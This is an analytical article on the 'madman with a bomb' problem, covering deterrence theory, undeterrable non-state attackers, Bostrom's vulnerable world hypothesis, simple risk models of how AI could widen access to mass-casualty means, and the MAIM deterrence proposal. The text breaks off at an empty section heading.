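# The "madman with a bomb" problem: non-state and irrational actors in AI catastrophic-risk analysis

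## Deterrence and the adversary it assumes

The "madman with a bomb" problem is the question of what protects a society once a weapon of mass harm reaches someone whom no threat can deter. Rivals can threaten the cities, economy and future of a government with a nuclear bomb, but they have nothing to threaten when the same bomb is held by a person with nothing to lose. The name is loose and slightly misleading, since many of the people it covers are not mad in any medical sense.

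The problem predates artificial intelligence, but it has become an AI policy question because capable AI systems may help individuals and small groups do things that once took a state laboratory. Strategists thinking about powerful AI have often drawn on nuclear deterrence theory. Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, considers this useful up to a point, because no other body of strategic thought has dealt with mutual vulnerability and escalation in such depth. But he notes that the theory matured in a world of unified states with tight control over arsenals that inspectors could measure. Private companies lead the development of advanced AI, and some publish their models for anyone to run.

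Non-state actors fit the original picture of the adversary even less well. These are people or groups acting without a government's authority, such as terrorist groups, cults, criminal gangs and lone attackers. They have also had less attention. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) observes that research on advanced AI and war has dealt almost exclusively with great powers.

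### How a threat deters

To deter someone is to persuade them not to act. Deterrence by punishment does this by threatening to hurt whoever acts, and deterrence by denial does it by making the act unlikely to succeed. Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* illustrates denial with a parked car. Cameras, anti-theft devices and an empty back seat lead a thief to choose an easier target. The prison sentence for car theft is an example of deterrence by punishment.

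Both kinds fit into one calculation. As Schaub (2009) sets it out, an adversary compares the expected value of defying a threat with the expected value of complying. Denial lowers the benefits of defiance and punishment raises its costs. In the simplest version, an actor attacks only if

**chance of success × benefit of success > chance of punishment × cost of punishment**

Suppose a government values a neighbour's province at 100, in arbitrary units, and thinks an invasion has a 0.5 chance of working. Its expected gain is 0.5 × 100 = 50. It also expects retaliation with probability 0.9 and would count that retaliation as a loss of 1,000, so its expected loss is 0.9 × 1,000 = 900. The government does not invade, because the expected loss is greater than the expected gain.

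This version assumes that a government loses nothing by staying at home, which is not always true. Invading is worth 50 − 900 = −850 to the government in the example. If it expected to lose 1,000 by staying at peace, perhaps through economic strangulation, then invading would be the better of two bad options. Japan's decision for war in 1941 is the usual historical example. The economist Thomas Schelling made the same point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), warning that an enemy left without any tolerable alternative may react like a trapped lion. So threats can fail to deter states too, though most states find the status quo bearable most of the time.

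Mutual assured destruction is deterrence by punishment taken to its limit. The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* defined "Assured Destruction" as the clear ability to destroy Soviet or Chinese society even after a surprise attack. When two rivals both have that ability, each is almost certain to be punished and to lose nearly everything it has, however well its own first strike goes. This depends on weapons that survive the first strike, which is one reason nuclear powers put missiles on submarines. It also depends on restraint, because, as Schelling pointed out, a threat of massive destruction works only with an implied promise not to carry it out if the other side complies. A government that expects destruction either way may as well strike first. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal under which states would threaten to sabotage a rival's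 bid for AI dominance, takes its name and much of its logic from this doctrine.

### What a threat needs from its target

Someone who expects or wants to die in the same attack loses nothing from punishment, so the right side becomes 0.9 × 0 = 0. Raising the chance of punishment from 0.9 to 1 doesn't change this. The left side is still 50, so the person attacks, and the defender can only influence the chance of success.

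If an attacker values success at 100, cutting the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.05 still leaves an expected gain of 5. Denial will change this person's mind only if trying means giving up something they care about, such as a year of work or their one chance at a death they think meaningful. If they value that loss at 10, they will attack at a 0.5 chance of success but not at 0.05. If they lose nothing they care about by trying, denial makes the attack more likely to fail but doesn't change their decision. An undeterrable actor is someone whose choice no available threat of punishment would change.

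Schelling thought that deterrence requires the two sides to share some interest, if only in avoiding the worst outcome. He remarked that threats often fail to control madmen and small children. In practice, an adversary needs four things to be deterrable, and a state usually has all of them.

Deterrence requires an adversary to value something that the other side can threaten. A state has many such things, while an individual has life, liberty and perhaps a family, and a government bound by law can threaten only the first two. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, in writings excerpted in *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), suggested that a small risk of utter destruction may deter a nation best, while the certainty of a small punishment might work better on a criminal. Both approaches are difficult to apply to a lone mass attacker, because no court can go beyond death or life imprisonment,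 and the certainty of punishment depends on catching the right person.

Deterrence also depends on being able to identify the attacker. In 1982 seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol capsules that someone had laced with cyanide, and no court has ever convicted anyone of the killings. If a poisoner with the values in the first example thought the chance of punishment was 0.05 instead of 0.9, the expected cost would drop from 900 to 50, exactly equal to the expected gain. Anonymity alone would account for this drop, and the poisoner could be entirely sane and fond of life.

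The adversary also has to perceive the threat correctly. Drawing on child discipline, Schelling argued that the target has to hear the threat through the surrounding noise, understand it, and believe that the other side will carry it out. Governments employ diplomats and intelligence services partly for this purpose, but a lone person with a grievance has no staff to assess threats for him.

Finally, deterrence assumes that the adversary controls its own members. A head of state who fears retaliation can order the generals to stand down, but the leader of a loose movement who fears it just as much may be unable to stop a splinter group. A movement with no leader has nobody to receive the threat.

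### Four things that pass for irrationality

Schelling objected to treating rationality as a single scale with the sane at one end. He described it as a collection of attributes that can fail separately. A person's values may be inconsistent, their calculations may be faulty, or their communications may break down, and a group may act erratically simply because its members want different things.

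Economists call people rational if they have consistent goals and choose means that serve them, whatever those goals are. Many terrorists meet this standard. A group that bombs barracks to make a foreign army leave has a goal, a theory of how to achieve it and targets that fit the theory. NSI (2024) reviews several models of how to deter such groups. The actors who are harder to deter differ from the government in the first example in several ways, and each difference changes a different number.

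| Case | Expected gain | Expected cost, as the person sees it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary government | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 | Holds back |
| Prizes destruction | 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000 | 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 | Attacks |
| Willing to die | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | Attacks |
| Deluded about punishment | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 | Attacks |
| Misjudges the risk of an accident | 1 × 100 = 100 | 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 | Goes ahead |

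People with coherent but destructive goals can reason well, but they want outcomes that others dread. The most extreme of them make up what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, the few who would destroy civilization even if they suffered heavily for it. *The Shattered Leviathan*, a 2026 essay on AI governance, stresses that such people are often intelligent and effective and merely start from different axioms. Its leading example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and whose members included scientists, engineers and physicians. A large enough threat would in principle still deter the person in the table, but the punishment would have to impose a loss of more than about 5,560 units instead of 1,000, and it is hard to see what a government could threaten that would be that severe.

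Willingness to die is a separate trait, and many people who have it, such as soldiers, do not want to destroy anything beyond their target. The essay's example is the Order of the Solar Temple, a religious movement whose leaders decided in the 1990s that its members would "transit" to the star Sirius. Seventy-four of them died in a series of murders and suicides. The essay classes them as "kamikaze" actors who cannot be deterred, which seems right for threats against their lives. However, they killed their own members, so the case provides little evidence about how often such groups attack outsiders. The leaders also moved towards this "exit" as legal investigations and internal quarrels mounted, so the prospect of punishment may have hastened it.

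Delusion can distort any term in the calculation. The person in the table wrongly believes that nobody will catch them. Another might think that the victims will rise again, or that a voice has already made the decision. Some deluded people would hold back if they saw the situation accurately, so the difficulty is convincing them of the facts, and a bigger punishment does not help with that.

The last row describes the reckless actor, who does not want a catastrophe but accepts or misjudges a serious risk of one. This person is sure of gaining 100 from a risky project and puts the chance of a ruinous accident at 0.01. If the true chance is 0.5, the expected loss is 500, and by their own values they should have stopped. Warnings, inspections and fines can all have some influence on the reckless actor, who has ordinary things they want to keep.

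These conditions are hard to tell apart from the outside. *The Shattered Leviathan* uses the Tylenol killer as an example of someone with an inscrutable motive that neither threats nor inclusion would affect. Yet federal investigators suspected a man convicted of trying to extort money from the manufacturer. If they were right, the motive was ordinary, and the killer escaped punishment for the murders because they could not be attributed to him.

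### Pretending to be mad

Strategists have long known that a reputation for madness, as distinct from madness itself, can be useful. The standard illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards disaster and the first to swerve loses. As the New Statesman describes it, a driver may do well to feign drunkenness or throw the steering wheel out of the window, because an opponent who sees this has a strong reason to swerve. Schelling explained that such tactics make sense because a threat works by changing what its target chooses, so anyone who visibly cannot choose, or cannot hear the threat, is hard to threaten. He also reported, second-hand, that patients in mental hospitals often seemed to cultivate attitudes that made them less open to disciplinary threats and better at coercing others. If so, a psychiatric diagnosis is a poor guide to whether someone responds to incentives.

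The journalist Jonathan Schell credited Schelling with naming the policy the "rationality of irrationality". In *Did Thomas C. Schelling Invent the Madman Theory?*, published by History News Network, the historian Jeffrey Kimball doubts that Schelling or his colleagues invented the idea or recommended it in the form that later became famous. They analyzed it and mostly criticized it.

The most famous example is what Richard Nixon called his "madman theory". He wanted North Vietnam and its Soviet backers to believe that he might do anything to end the Vietnam War. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The Movement and the "Madman"* (2023) show that a White House memorandum of March 1969 proposed making the Soviets worry that Washington was losing patience and "may get out of control". They also describe a secret worldwide nuclear alert that the United States ran from 13 to 30 October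 that year. Bombers, aircraft carriers and missile submarines were on the move, and warships shadowed Soviet merchant vessels bound for Haiphong. The aim was to jolt Moscow into pressing Hanoi for concessions.

Nixon's attempt to appear mad failed. According to the Los Angeles Times, Moscow showed no concern, possibly because it did not care, had less influence over Hanoi than Nixon supposed, or never noticed. Kimball allows that the tactic has worked for some rulers in history, but it can work only if the adversary notices it.

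The episode also shows how a feigned madman differs from an undeterrable attacker. Nixon had a demand, and the threat would have ended once it was met. He was also open to pressure. That autumn he dropped a plan to mine and bomb North Vietnam as large anti-war demonstrations approached and he worried aloud about the public reaction. An undeterrable attacker may have no demand that anyone could meet, and usually tries to stay hidden until the attack. A government that mistakes one for the other may make concessions to a bluff or wait for a bargain that was never available.

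### Attempts, successes and severity

If threats cannot stop everyone, a planner needs a way to see what else might reduce the harm. Kempkey and colleagues use a standard risk model for catastrophic terrorism:

**expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity**

The attempt rate is how often people attempt an attack, the success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and severity is how much harm a successful attack does. Suppose ten groups a decade attempt a mass-casualty attack, one attempt in fifty succeeds, and each success kills 10,000 people. Expected harm is then 10 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 2,000 deaths a decade.

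Threats of punishment act on the first factor. If half of the ten groups are undeterrable, even flawless threats only reduce the figure to 1,000. Denial acts mainly on the second factor, by guarding materials, vetting buyers and hardening targets, but it also affects the first when would-be attackers see poor odds and give up. Resilience acts on the third, through hospitals, vaccines, backup systems and other measures that limit the damage. Both denial and resilience still help against groups that threats can't deter. Kahn made a similar list for nuclear arms control, which he thought could make dangerous events rarer, make them less likely to start a war, or reduce the damage if war came.

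AI could change several of these factors at once. Kempkey and colleagues judge that AI help with planning will probably raise both the number of attempts and the share that succeed. They are less sure about its effect on severity, because attackers would still face physical obstacles. They estimate only the direction of change, not its size, and they assume that non-state actors get access to sufficiently capable systems.

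A single figure for expected deaths also hides how the harm is spread. One attempt a decade, with a 1 in 5,000 chance of killing ten million people, comes to 2,000 expected deaths as well. Police and planners can learn from the failures when there are ten attempts a decade, but when there is only one they have almost nothing to learn from, and the estimate itself becomes largely a guess.

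## Rare motives and widespread means

How often people attempt a catastrophic attack depends on how many could carry one out and how likely each of them is to try. The number with access to the worst weapons has always been tiny. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and there is no sign that any non-state actor has ever had one. If millions of people could do comparable damage, the few willing to do it would be a danger even if nearly everyone else was harmless. On this view, the number of people with the means matters more than the character of a typical one.

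### Easy nukes

The best-known statement of the argument is a thought experiment in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction, which makes nuclear bombs possible. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

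Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but Bostrom doubts that he could have. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, and each explanation would have spread the secret further. A government could have closed the physics departments, but the expelled researchers would have speculated about the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. The remaining option is to confiscate the materials, which Bostrom thinks would become politically possible only after bombs had destroyed a few cities. In his optimistic scenario, people abandon the cities, and the authorities enforce the ban with informants, house raids and summary executions. In his pessimistic scenario, society breaks down until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

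Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough from its "semi-anarchic default condition".

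This refers to the present world order, which he describes by three features. States have limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone strongly opposes. The world also cannot dependably solve global coordination problems, especially where states see their vital security at stake. Finally, people's motives vary widely, with many people acting largely out of self-interest and a few belonging to the apocalyptic residual.

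Bostrom defines "devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the danger would justify drastic countermeasures. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

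### Ease and destructiveness

Bostrom uses the term Type-1 vulnerability for a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The more destruction a single attack causes, the harder the technology can be to use and still meet this definition. He illustrates this with two scenarios that require the same effort from the attackers.

In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky bomb with a yield of a few kilotons. A well-funded terrorist organization would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive, so this might not count as a civilizational vulnerability. In "moderately easy bio-doom", a similar team needs a year to make a biological agent that could kill billions of people after a single release. One team succeeding anywhere would be enough to cause this, and Bostrom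 expects that civilization would probably last only a few years.

The original easy nukes are at the opposite extreme. One bomb destroys one city, so devastating civilization would take hundreds of attackers. Bostrom thinks hundreds would come forward, out of ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, delusion, greed or curiosity. Several of these motives are not apocalyptic. An extortionist who blows up a city to make his next threat believable, for example, wants money and needs a functioning economy to spend it in. So the group that could bring civilization down one city at a time is larger than the strict apocalyptic residual.

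Bostrom contrasts this with a Type-2a vulnerability, in which a few powerful actors have both the means to cause devastation and ordinary incentives to do so. His example is a world where navies can easily track missile submarines, so a surprise attack could wipe out a rival's arsenal. Each government would then have a strong reason to strike first. This danger doesn't require anyone to have unusual motives. Changing the incentives, for example by making submarines hard to find, would remove much of it. With easy nukes there is no comparable incentive to change, because few of the attackers would have ordinary motives.

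### Counting the actors

Let N be the number of actors with the means to carry out an attack, and let q be the chance that any one of them both tries and succeeds in a given year. The chance that a particular actor does not carry out a successful attack that year is 1 − q. If the actors decide independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − q) multiplied by itself N times, so

**P(at least one attack) = 1 − (1 − q)^N**

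Suppose q is one in a million. With nine actors, the yearly chance of an attack is about 0.0009%. With a thousand actors it is 0.1%, and with a million it is 63%. When N × q is small, the chance of an attack is roughly N × q, so doubling the number of capable people doubles the risk. Once N × q is well above one, an attack is nearly certain, and further growth in N mainly adds attacks.

The same formula covers Type-2a if q is large instead of N. If nine governments each had a one in ten chance of launching a first strike in a given year, the probability of at least one first strike that year would be 61%, almost the same as for a million people with a one in a million chance each. Incentives can therefore be as dangerous as a large number of actors, but the incentives have to be strong enough to move the typical actor to act.

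With a million actors, the typical one has little effect on the risk. If one person is certain to attack successfully and the other 999,999 never would, the average q is still one in a million, but the chance of an attack is 100%, compared with 63% when everyone has the same q. Improving the character of the other 999,999 wouldn't lower that chance.

*Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) compares two imaginary worlds. In world A, almost everyone has access to weapons that could destroy the world, but the inhabitants are peaceniks. World B has only one such weapon, which a quarter of the population can access, and the inhabitants are psychopaths. Torres concludes that world B is the riskier place to live, so character can matter more than access. That conclusion holds, but world A is safe only because all its people are peaceful. If it had eight billion inhabitants, keeping the yearly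 chance of destruction below 1% would require each person's yearly chance of using a weapon to average less than about one in 800 billion. Making the typical person kinder would not achieve this if the most violent few stayed the same.

John Sotos, a physician, extended the calculation over many years to ask how long a technical civilization lasts once many of its members can end it. In Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the chance of surviving y years is (1 − q)^(N × y). Setting this equal to one half, and using the fact that the natural logarithm of 1 − q is very close to −q when q is small, gives

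**median survival ≈ 0.7 ÷ (N × q) years**

With 10,000 capable people and q at one in ten million, the median time until civilization ends is about 700 years, and there is a 1% chance that it ends within the first ten. With a million capable people, q would have to be one in a billion to give the same result.

To gauge how large N might become, Sotos searched the medical database PubMed for articles indexed under "genetic techniques". Articles from 2008 to 2015 listed about 1.56 million author names, roughly 180,000 of which appeared on five or more articles. He acknowledges that far fewer people actually engineer organisms. Publishing on genetics also requires far less ability than making a weapon and delivering it worldwide, so these figures describe a pool of potential talent and are a poor guide to N today. Sotos assumes in his model that any weapon someone triggers will work, and that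 N and q stay constant for centuries. Defences can lower N in the model, but he doubts they would keep it at zero for long, since defenders might have to develop and distribute a different remedy for each new kind of attack.

### Skill and the wish to kill

In an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covered on 26 January, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggests why catastrophic attacks by individuals have been so rare. Such an attack requires both ability and motive, and he suspects that people with one tend to lack the other. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a great deal to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill many people but probably lacks the skill.

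There are exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001. Amodei argues that these cases became huge stories because they were so unusual, and points out that neither man used a contagious agent.

Amodei says selection may explain why some studies find many terrorists to be fairly well educated, which seems to conflict with this argument. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 skilled people wants to commit a mass killing, and 1 in 100 unskilled people does. Among 1,000 skilled people and a million unskilled people, one skilled person and 10,000 unskilled people would have the motive. If the attack requires skill, every successful attacker will be skilled, even though skilled people are ten times less likely to want to attack. Amodei predicts that if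 the skill barrier fell, many of the 10,000 would begin to attack, much as less skilled people already commit school shootings.

He fears that AI will lower this barrier by guiding a person of average ability through a technical process over weeks or months, much as a support line helps someone repair a computer. If he is right about who has the motive, this is worse than simply training more biologists. Training more biologists would raise N without changing q much, but AI would raise both, because the people it adds would be more likely to want to use the means.

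Suppose, as an invented example, that 3 million people have the means to attack, one in 100,000 of them is motivated to do so in a given year, and 1% of those who try succeed. Then 30 people try each year, the expected number of successful attacks is 30 × 0.01 = 0.3, and the chance of at least one is 26% a year. The result depends heavily on the share of people with the motive, which nobody has measured.

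| Share motivated | People who try each year | Expected successes a year | Yearly chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 300 | 3 | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 30 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.3% |

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, used past cases, surveys and expert interviews to estimate the numbers in a calculation of this kind. He estimated that about 89,000 people, acting alone or in very small groups, could now engineer a virus to cause an epidemic, and that the chance of one of them doing so is 0.15% a year. He then supposed that AI enabled a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped with planning the attack. Without new safeguards, the number of capable people would rise to 981,000, the chance of an epidemic to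 about 1% a year, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

In these estimates N rises elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because the newcomers are on average less likely to try. Righetti assumes that, among people able to make a virus, about 0.3 per million biologists with laboratory doctorates would attempt it in a given year. For science and engineering graduates, he assumes a tenth of that rate at present and a fifth once AI help is available. These assumptions are in tension with Amodei's view that people with the skill tend to lack the motive, and vice versa. Both could still be right, since a person may want to kill and never think of making a virus, while a biologist with a grievance is more likely to think of it. But if Righetti is right, spreading the means to less skilled people adds less risk per person than Amodei fears, though it can still add a lot in total because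 there are so many of them.

### Is q one number?

Righetti's 90% range for the yearly risk with AI help runs from 0.15% to almost 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) reviewed his work, and their median estimates were somewhat lower, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. This spread is to be expected, since nobody has carried out this kind of attack.

Uncertainty of this sort also means that putting a single best guess for q into the formula overstates the chance of an attack. Suppose there are a million capable people, and q is either zero or two in a million, with equal probability. The chance of an attack is half of 0% plus half of 86%, or 43%. Using the average q of one in a million gives the 63% from before, which is too high. Real differences between people have the opposite effect, so the formula understates the chance when, as in the earlier example,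 one person in a million is certain to attack.

Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that people with the motive to kill may not want to use a disease. It might infect the attacker, it is hard to aim at chosen victims, and it does not suit the military fantasies that many violent people have. The work could also take months, and most disturbed individuals lack the patience for that. He nevertheless calls this "very flimsy protection", because motives can change for no obvious reason and ideological terrorists, such as the 9/11 hijackers, have been willing to prepare for a long time. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he expects the risk to add up over several years and millions of people.

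The formula also assumes that actors decide independently, which is doubtful because killers copy one another. Amodei mentions that serial killing was common in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s and that mass shootings became more common later, with no change in technology to explain the shift. Bostrom expects similar copying with easy nukes, because after the first attack everyone would know that it could be done and more people would think of doing it.

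When attackers copy one another, attacks cluster. An average of 0.3 attacks a year could mean three attacks in one year out of ten and none in the other nine. The yearly chance of at least one attack would then be 10%, instead of the 26% expected if attacks were independent. In the bio-doom scenario, where one success is enough, clustering at a fixed average makes people safer. With easy nukes, clustering could be worse, because hospitals and governments would have to deal with several destroyed cities at once. But copying may also raise the average, which would make both scenarios more dangerous. A first attack could lead governments to restrict access, which would reduce N, though perhaps too late.

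### Who belongs to the residual

Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, agree that among eight billion people, a few are practically bound to conclude that wiping out humanity would solve their problems. But they doubt that one person could do it alone. A team is more likely to succeed, and all its members would have to share the motive or at least go along with it, which would usually require an ideology.

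Kallenborn and Ackerman see three plausible candidates. Some believers hold that a corrupt world has to perish so that a better one can begin. Some extreme environmentalists think the rest of nature would be better off without humans. Strong negative utilitarians hold that morality is about reducing suffering, and in 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that this seems to recommend painlessly killing everyone. They found no non-state actor that openly adopted this last view. Jehn (2026), in *Who shapes global risk?*, has since linked the 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs to efilism, a related ideology that opposes human reproduction, though the attack used only conventional explosives.

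The need for a team lowers the risk, but it is hard to say by how much. Five people who share a motive found in one person in 100,000 would almost never come together by chance, but people with rare beliefs look for each other, and leaders recruit. AI could also weaken this protection by doing some of the work an attacker would otherwise need colleagues for.

In *Agential Risks* (2016), Torres narrows the group further by asking who would press a button that killed everyone. Such a person must be willing to die and want everyone else dead, which rules out nearly all states and political terrorists. The Irish Republican Army, for instance, could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland in a world without people. Torres worries more about individuals with private grievances, and thinks the two students who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 would plausibly have pressed the button. They planted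 propane bombs in the cafeteria, where there were 488 students at the time, but the bombs failed to explode. Jehn adds that one of them, Eric Harris, wrote in his diaries of wanting to kill mankind. Writing this is still far from spending months on a weapon that would do it.

Would-be destroyers also differ in their aims. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* separates four: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, setting off a global war, and causing extinction. Many dangerous actors hold only one of these. Jehn doubts that some of the standard examples wanted any of these outcomes, citing interviews in which members of Aum Shinrikyo said they expected to survive an apocalypse that others would cause. Apocalyptic talk may also serve to attract recruits or hold a group together.

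This suggests that very few people want human extinction, and Kallenborn and Ackerman judge the risk of terrorists causing extinction or the collapse of civilization to be extremely low in the near to medium term. The rarity of this motive is a weaker objection to Bostrom's argument, because a person can cause devastation without wanting extinction. Someone who hopes to kill thousands with a contagious disease might kill many millions by mistake.

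The size of the residual may also depend on what governments do. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that the residual is not a fixed group of people and that, in a significant fraction of cases, totalitarianism is what puts someone in it. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, heavy surveillance aimed at catching the residual might enlarge it, so an attempt to control N could raise q. Ćirković has no estimate of how strong the effect is, and his main case is fictional, so this is best read as a hypothesis.

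### Has the power of individuals grown?

Bostrom's argument is conditional, and the economist Robin Hanson doubts that the condition is coming true. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 reply on Overcoming Bias, he writes that many people in the technology world believe individuals are becoming able to do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poisons, germs or computers, but that he had yet to see a data series showing this trend for any of them. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone living 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that weapons had become much more lethal up to the hydrogen bomb, but that assault rifles and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar. The heaviest weapons also need large support teams, and Sandberg had found no strong trend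 in the damage that small actors do.

Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". Policies designed around extreme and unlikely scenarios may turn out badly, and for every scenario in which stronger government saves the world there may be another in which it does great harm. This is a fair warning about what to infer from the easy nukes thought experiment, which shows that a black ball is conceivable but not how likely one is.

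A flat record of past damage is also weaker evidence than it looks, because having the means is a matter of degree. An attacker has to complete a series of steps and can fail at any of them. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models biological attacks this way, with a few powerful actors and many weak ones. In the model, an attack that requires many steps most likely comes from a powerful actor, even though weak ones are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

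A simplified version shows why. Suppose one strong actor passes each step with probability 0.9, 1,000 weak actors each pass each step with probability 0.3, and every actor makes one attempt. With ten steps, the strong actor has a 35% chance of success (0.9^10), while the weak actors together can expect about 0.006 successes (1,000 × 0.3^10). With six steps, the strong actor's chance rises to 53% and the weak actors' expected successes rise to 0.7. With three steps, the weak actors can expect 27 successes.

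For now, this supports critics of the lone-attacker scenario. Jehn argues that most of the power to cause a global catastrophe still lies with institutions such as armies, fossil fuel producers and large AI companies. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, quotes a similar complaint from Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, the co-author of the risk-chain model, that AI companies focus too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglect states and organized groups. But in the simplified example, the weak actors' expected successes stay below one until only five steps are left, then more than triple with each further step removed. A plot of the damage done by individuals would show almost nothing until late in that process. Hanson's missing trend is therefore to be expected both if the steps are not disappearing and if several already have.

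## Deterring states, denying everyone else

A handful of powerful governments and a large number of weak attackers may need different remedies. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, proposes that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance. It also proposes that they keep the most dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and anyone else on whom deterrence may not work. These two proposals are more relevant to the "madman" problem than the paper's third, which is that states use AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces.

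### From espionage to strikes on data centres

The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly every cognitive task. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains why one state's lead would alarm the others. A government with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers could develop new weapons faster than anyone else, and might find a way round its rivals' nuclear forces. Promises of peaceful use would not help much, since Russia would hardly rely on one from the United States. Rivals would also be in danger if the leading state lost control of its system.

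They think the most likely route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which fully autonomous AI systems carry out AI research and design their own successors. Progress could then be so fast that a lead of a few months becomes overwhelming.

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals would sabotage a state's bid for AI dominance before it succeeded. They would begin with espionage to find out what the other side was building. The next steps are covert sabotage that degrades model training, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A government that expects this should see little point in trying for dominance, and if it tries anyway, each step gives it another chance to back down.

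Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers, whether or not anyone signs an agreement. States have both the motive and the means for sabotage. As Hendrycks and Khoja point out, frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in large, hot buildings that are hard to put underground, its supply chains are fragile, and security at most laboratories is lax. Intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks. The paper recommends a safer version of this default, in which governments discuss their limits in advance, agree on steps of escalation and eventually let each other verify what they are doing. The threat is supposed to run in both directions. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, asked American readers to imagine how their own government would react if Beijing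 took the lead.

Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to act before the rival succeeds. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic model of a race to human-level AI, helps to show why. In its version of a nuclear standoff, a first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

**V\* = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π**

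where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I is a fixed cost of trying. Suppose I is 10 and D is 1,000. If the strike has a 0.1 chance of disarming the enemy, it pays only for a prize above 9,100. If the chance is 0.9, a prize of about 122 is enough. Missile submarines keep π close to zero and so keep the threshold high. The model assumes that whoever wins the AI race, and keeps control of the system, dominates the loser in every domain. The loser then has no second strike, and anyone who wants to threaten the leader has to do it beforehand.

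### Intent and capability

MAIM constrains a government's intent by giving it a reason not to pursue dominance, though the government remains able to. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not extend this approach to terrorists and other rogue actors, whom they call "less predictable". They want to limit what these actors can do, so that intent matters less, and they require that destabilizing capabilities be "restricted to rational actors".

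*Superintelligence Strategy* lists three measures for keeping dangerous AI from everyone else: compute security, which tracks advanced AI chips; information security, which protects models from theft; and AI security, which builds safeguards into the models themselves. In the earlier formula, MAIM is meant to lower q, the chance that an actor attacks, for a few governments, while these measures are meant to keep N, the number of actors with the means, from growing.

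This distinction differs from the one between punishment and denial, because most of MAIM is itself denial. The saboteur wrecks the project and leaves the rest of the country alone. But the threat of sabotage works best when nobody has to carry it out, which requires the other government to notice the threat, believe it and care about it. Capability limits, like a locked laboratory, work even against someone who is deluded, suicidal or unaware of them. But they have to hold against everyone who might try to get past them, while MAIM has to persuade only the few governments that could build such a system.

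The strategy works only on actors whom threats can deter, and the paper in effect uses statehood as a stand-in for that. "Rational" is a poor label for such actors, since many terrorists are rational too.

### Thresholds that nobody can see

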